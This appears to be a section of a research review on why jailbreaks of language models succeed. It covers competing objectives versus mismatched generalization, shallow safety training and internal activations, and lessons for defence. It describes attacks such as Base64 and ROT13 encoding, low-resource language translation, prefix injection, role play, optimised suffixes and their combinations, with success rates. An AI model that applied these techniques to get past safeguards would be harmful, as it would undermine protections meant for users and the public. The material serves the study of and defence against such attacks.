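A jailbroken model may give a bad answer because it is withholding a better one or because it can't produce one. Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to distinguish these explanations.

Researchers first applied the 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, an open model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, so a jailbreak cannot make it more willing, and any change in its score should come from a change in ability. In a second experiment, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and gave them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models also tended to harm the answers most. In an earlier run, GPT-4 got 78% of a similar set of questions right when asked normally and 35% when the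 questions were written in ROT13.

The finding is plausible, but the researchers' measure of willingness probably exaggerates it. They counted a reply as willing if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases, a method that their own comparison with human raters had shown to give badly inflated results. A jailbreak that makes a model produce nonsense also removes those phrases, so it would appear to lower refusals while scoring badly on MMLU. A few such jailbreaks could create much of the pattern.

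Dolphin is also an imperfect stand-in for GPT-4. It scored near zero on Base64 requests because it could not understand them, so its results are weak evidence of how much the combined attacks degrade the answers of a model that can. Models evidently differ a great deal in how well they read encoded text, as the contrast between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had already shown, and an encoded attack may reduce answer quality less on a model that handles the encoding more easily.

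The 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues is the clearest example of how much the choice of measure can change a result. They tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, with 50 requests for each. One kind translated the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translated the model's reply back into English. It ranked first, with 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), when replies without a refusal phrase counted as successes, but last, with four successes (2.7%), when a language model judged the replies following StrongREJECT's instructions.

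The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final replies to find out why. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, apparently taking translation to be the task. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the combination attacks, and they used a different grading model from StrongREJECT's without checking its accuracy against human ratings. But the combination attacks also disguise the request, so a model may decode it without answering. Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand, which protected them from the crudest errors in grading them. Their rates of 0.81 to 0.94 for combination_3 are good evidence that the models stopped refusing, but much weaker evidence of how much help an attacker would have received.

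## Later tests of the explanation and of its lessons for defence

Wei and colleagues had only indirect evidence for the two failures, and they called for open copies of safety-trained models that researchers could study in detail. Others have since built both failures into a tiny model and examined the internal activity of open chatbots, such as Meta's Llama, during jailbreaks. This work needs access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so it mostly covers small open models rather than the leading commercial ones.

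### Building both failures into an artificial language

The most controlled test is in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* by Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024). They trained a model with about three million parameters on an artificial language, which let them decide exactly what safety training covered.

Each input consisted of a string of 15 to 25 symbols and two instructions. Each instruction told the model to replace every symbol with another according to a fixed table, and the model had to apply both and write out the result. The strings came from two families. Of the ten instructions used in safety training, eight counted as safe and two as unsafe with one family, and the numbers were reversed with the other. Safety therefore depended on both the instruction and the string, much as the safety of a real request depends on both the task and its subject. Designing a bicycle and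 recounting the history of bombs are harmless, but designing a bomb is not. In safety training, the model learned to refuse unsafe inputs by answering with a row of identical "null" symbols.

To imitate mismatched generalization, the researchers kept two further instructions out of safety training. Each did the same thing as one of the other ten, much as a foreign word can mean the same thing as a familiar one. The researchers imitated competing objectives in two ways. In the first, they paired an instruction that was safe for the string with one that was unsafe for it. In the second, the string mixed both families, so the same instructions were safe for part of it and unsafe for the rest.

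The table shows how accurately the model produced the forbidden output, in percent, on 1,000 test inputs of each kind. Supervised training has the model imitate safe answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also shows it worse answers to avoid, and unlearning penalizes the unsafe answer directly.

| Safety training | Plain unsafe input | Competing objectives, mixed instructions | Competing objectives, mixed string | Mismatched generalization |
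|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

Both failures therefore appeared when the researchers created the conditions for them, even after the stronger kinds of training. The percentages are more useful for comparing columns than as literal success rates. On plain unsafe inputs, the DPO model also scored 99.6% for producing the refusal, and 99.6% and 11.8% cannot both be shares of the same answers because they add up to more than 100%.

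To see what happened inside the model, Jain and colleagues recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer computes from an input. They averaged these over safe inputs (μ_S) and over unsafe ones (μ_U), then measured how far the activations a(x) of any input x lay from each average:

τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_U‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_S‖

An input at distance 5 from the unsafe average and 2 from the safe one has a τ of 3 (5 − 2). A positive τ means the input looks more like a safe input than an unsafe one, and a negative τ means the reverse. Safety training separated safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. Successful jailbreaks of both kinds had activations close to those of safe inputs, and the activations were closer for more effective attacks.

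The researchers also compared the model's weights before and after safety training. The change strongly affected how the model processed unsafe inputs but had little effect on safe inputs or successful jailbreaks. When the researchers amplified this change, the supervised model resisted jailbreaks better and still handled safe inputs well. This is evidence that the change causes refusals and that jailbreaks work because it has little effect on them.

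Jain and colleagues examined activations only for successful attacks. A model that answers an input must have processed it somewhat like a safe one, so part of the similarity is unsurprising, and a comparison with failed attacks would have been more informative. The test also doesn't fully separate competing objectives from mismatched generalization. The inputs that represented competing objectives paired a safe instruction with an unsafe one, but in safety training the two instructions were always both safe or both unsafe, so these inputs were unfamiliar too. The study had no equivalent of prefix injection and did not combine attacks.

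Researchers repeated some measurements on Llama 2 and Llama 3, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe requests, and found similar clusters in the chat versions. These checks used plain requests, not jailbreaks. *JailbreakLens* (2024) partly fills that gap by testing seven jailbreak methods on five full-sized chatbots. The jailbreaks again moved harmful requests towards the safe cluster.

### Safety training that barely reaches past the opening

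Wei and colleagues attributed the success of prefix injection to pretraining, which makes a refusal unlikely after an agreeable opening. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues traced the weakness to safety training itself, which they found mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x can be split into two factors:

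P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

If training makes the first token of a harmful answer, h₁, almost impossible, the whole answer becomes almost impossible, even if the probability of the rest given h₁ stays as high as before. Ordinary training has little reason to lower that second probability. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for what it would write after a harmful opening.

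Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began its reply with one of two stock refusal phrases on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. Starting its answers with a refusal phrase cut that rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore look safe if training changes only how its answers begin. The probabilities that the chat and pretrained versions gave to each token of a harmful answer differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less after that.

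They then tested the reverse case by writing the start of a harmful answer and letting the chat model continue. The model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 57.0% when given 40. To fix this, they trained it further on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully but switch to a refusal partway through, mixed with ordinary harmless requests. The rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, with only a slight loss of quality on harmless instructions.

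This account of prefix injection is more precise. It explains that the model falls back on its pretraining after the opening because safety training has left the rest of the answer almost unchanged. However, supplying an opening is more powerful than asking for one, and the attackers in the 2023 study could only ask. Claude v1.3 could ignore that request.

Later work suggests that a model can still refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), two open models refused at most 4% of the time when given the start of a harmful answer. Targeted changes to their internal activity raised refusals to between 24% and 78%, and the answers stayed coherent.

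### One mechanism, two or many

Some studies of real chatbots support the idea of competing objectives. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) switched off individual attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, during a jailbreak of two models with about seven billion parameters. The attack succeeded more often without some heads, which they called safety heads, and less often without others, which they called continuation heads.

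Strengthening three safety heads fivefold in Llama 2 cut the attack's success rate on one set of requests from 16.0% to 4.4%, while strengthening three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. This is causal evidence of two opposing influences inside the model. But the researchers named the heads after their effect on a single type of jailbreak, so the names don't show that continuing text is the continuation heads' general function.

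Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) offer weaker support in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*. They found that the parts of Llama 2 most involved in a jailbreak drew on the system prompt, the harmful request and the attack text at once, and they took this as a sign of competing objectives. The finding shows that the model used all three, but not that its objectives conflicted.

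The closest match to the two-way division comes from Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, who separated two internal signals. One reflects whether the model registers a request as harmful, and the other whether it is about to refuse. The researchers found each signal by subtracting a model's average activations on 300 harmless requests from those on 300 harmful ones, at different points in the prompt. They then looked at successful jailbreaks of three kinds:

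- Under a role-play attack, the harm signal stayed on but the refusal signal dropped. The model registered the danger and answered anyway, as competing objectives would predict.
- When the attack disguised the request as computer code, both signals dropped and the prompt looked harmless. Mismatched generalization predicts this.
- When another language model had reworded the request, the harm signal dropped but the refusal signal stayed on. Neither failure clearly predicts this.

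The role-play result also complicates the finding that jailbreaks look like safe inputs. Jain and colleagues reduced all of a layer's activity to a single distance, which could hide a harm signal that is still present.

Other researchers have looked for a single mechanism behind all jailbreaks. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) found that attention to the harmful part of a prompt fell in four open models as three different kinds of attack took effect. In one model, median attention fell from about 0.8 of its normal level to 0.3 while the researchers refined an attack of fixed length, so the length added to the prompt can't alone explain the drop. But none of the three attacks encoded the request, so the result may not extend to Base64.

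Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods, some of them from the 2023 study, to 300 harmful requests, and trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether an attack would succeed. The classifiers were right at least 70% of the time on attack methods they had been trained on, but often did worse than guessing on a method left out of their training. If one mechanism lay behind every jailbreak, they should have done better on the omitted method. The result would also be hard to explain with two mechanisms, unless each looks different from one attack to the next.

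The division has lasted better as a way to classify attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts them into the original two groups. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) kept both groups and added a third for attacks that exploit a lack of robustness where safety training has too few examples. They also needed a separate class for mixed attacks, which would include the 2023 combinations.

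### Training against known attacks

Wei and colleagues drew three lessons for defence. The first was that training a model to refuse particular kinds of attack is not enough. Their example was Claude v1.3, which was apparently trained against role play but was still vulnerable to combination attacks. They reported that every role-play attack failed on it, but in their results one role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat produced harmful answers to about three of the 32 requests.

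Kirch and colleagues' classifiers performed poorly on new jailbreak methods, which supports the lesson that a detector trained on known jailbreaks may be of little use against later ones.

Training aimed at an underlying weakness seems to carry over better to new attacks. Qi and colleagues trained their model only to recover from harmful openings, but it also became more resistant to two attacks that were not in the training examples. Machine-optimized suffixes, which are strings of text added to the end of a request, had succeeded 65.6% of the time on a standard set of requests and now succeeded 19.0% of the time. On the researchers' own set, the success rate of attacks that vary the sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. This result narrows the first lesson but doesn't overturn it. Developers can protect a model against attacks they have not seen if those attacks share a cause with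 the ones they trained on.

### Whether scale helps

The second lesson was that larger models and more data would not solve the problem by themselves. Wei and colleagues argued that competing objectives arise from what developers train a model to do, not from its size. They suggested that a full solution might mean including human values from the start of pretraining. The repair by Qi and colleagues suggests that changes to the later stages of training can help a good deal. It also supports the main argument, because the improvement came from different training examples, not a bigger model.

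Wei and colleagues thought scale could make mismatched generalization worse, as it seemed to have done with Base64 between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They expected later models to master more encodings, such as ROT13, and warned of a "combinatorially growing attack surface", meaning that each new ability can be combined with all the others. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) similarly predicts that attacks using ciphers or less common languages, which tend to produce poor answers now, may become more dangerous as models improve.

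The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 may have differed in their safety training as well as in size. A fair test would compare how often encoded attacks succeed against models of several sizes that had the same safety training.

Greater ability can also help a model refuse, as when GPT-4 decoded a Base64 request and then rejected it. A model that couldn't read Base64 would not have recognized the request as harmful, though it would also have been useless to the attacker. Whether scale widens the gap between a model's capabilities and its safety training depends on how much of the new ability developers use for safety.

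### Matching safety to ability

The third lesson, safety-capability parity, is that the mechanisms that protect a model should be as sophisticated as the model. Wei and colleagues gave the example of a filter run by a weaker model. If the filter can't read Base64, it can't tell that an encoded request or answer is harmful. Human reviewers may have the same difficulty. Attackers can also use a capable model to help attack itself. In one of the 2023 tests, GPT-4 picked out the sensitive words in each request so that the attack could disguise them. This attack succeeded on about 11 of the 32 requests against GPT-4 and 19 against Claude.

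Safety-capability parity is not strictly necessary to defend against encodings, because a weak filter could block all text it can't read. Such a filter would also block people with legitimate reasons to use encoded text, and it would miss disguises that look like ordinary writing. The argument for parity is strongest for disguises that only a capable model can recognize.

One way to achieve parity is to have the model guard itself. Chua and colleagues found that when a jailbreak hid the harm in a request, the model often detected it while writing the answer. This detection was strong for role play and reworded requests but weaker for requests disguised as code, and it came after the model was already committed to answering. They therefore trained models to link detection of harm to refusal, both when reading a request and when answering it. Across four kinds of jailbreak, this cut the average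 success rate to less than a quarter of its previous level on versions of Llama and Qwen with about eight billion parameters, without making them refuse harmless requests more often.

*ShallowDefend*, a paper from October 2026, describes the safety training of current models as still shallow. In its defence, the model writes an assessment of the request and a decision before answering. The decision still comes early but no longer depends on a few fragile words of refusal.

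OpenAI's deliberative alignment also has a model reason about whether a request is safe before answering. In principle, this could help with encoded requests, because the model can decode the text while reasoning and judge the decoded version.

The method has not made models immune to combinations. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, reported that combining techniques raised the success rate from 14.3% to 71.4% on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that they describe as trained this way. These rates correspond to one and five of the seven harm categories tested. With so few categories, chance alone could produce a gap of four at least one time in eight. Two techniques together also did as well as all three, so the result supports combining techniques but not the idea that more are always better.

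Shida and colleagues used different techniques from those in the 2023 combinations. Souly and colleagues included all three of the original combinations in their retest on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Kirch and colleagues used some of the same individual techniques on five open models with three to eight billion parameters. The median success rate per method ranged from 2% to 26%, depending on the model, and none of the three combinations was the most successful method on any model. The newest models in either retest date from 2024, so neither shows how the combinations would perform against the leading models of 2026.
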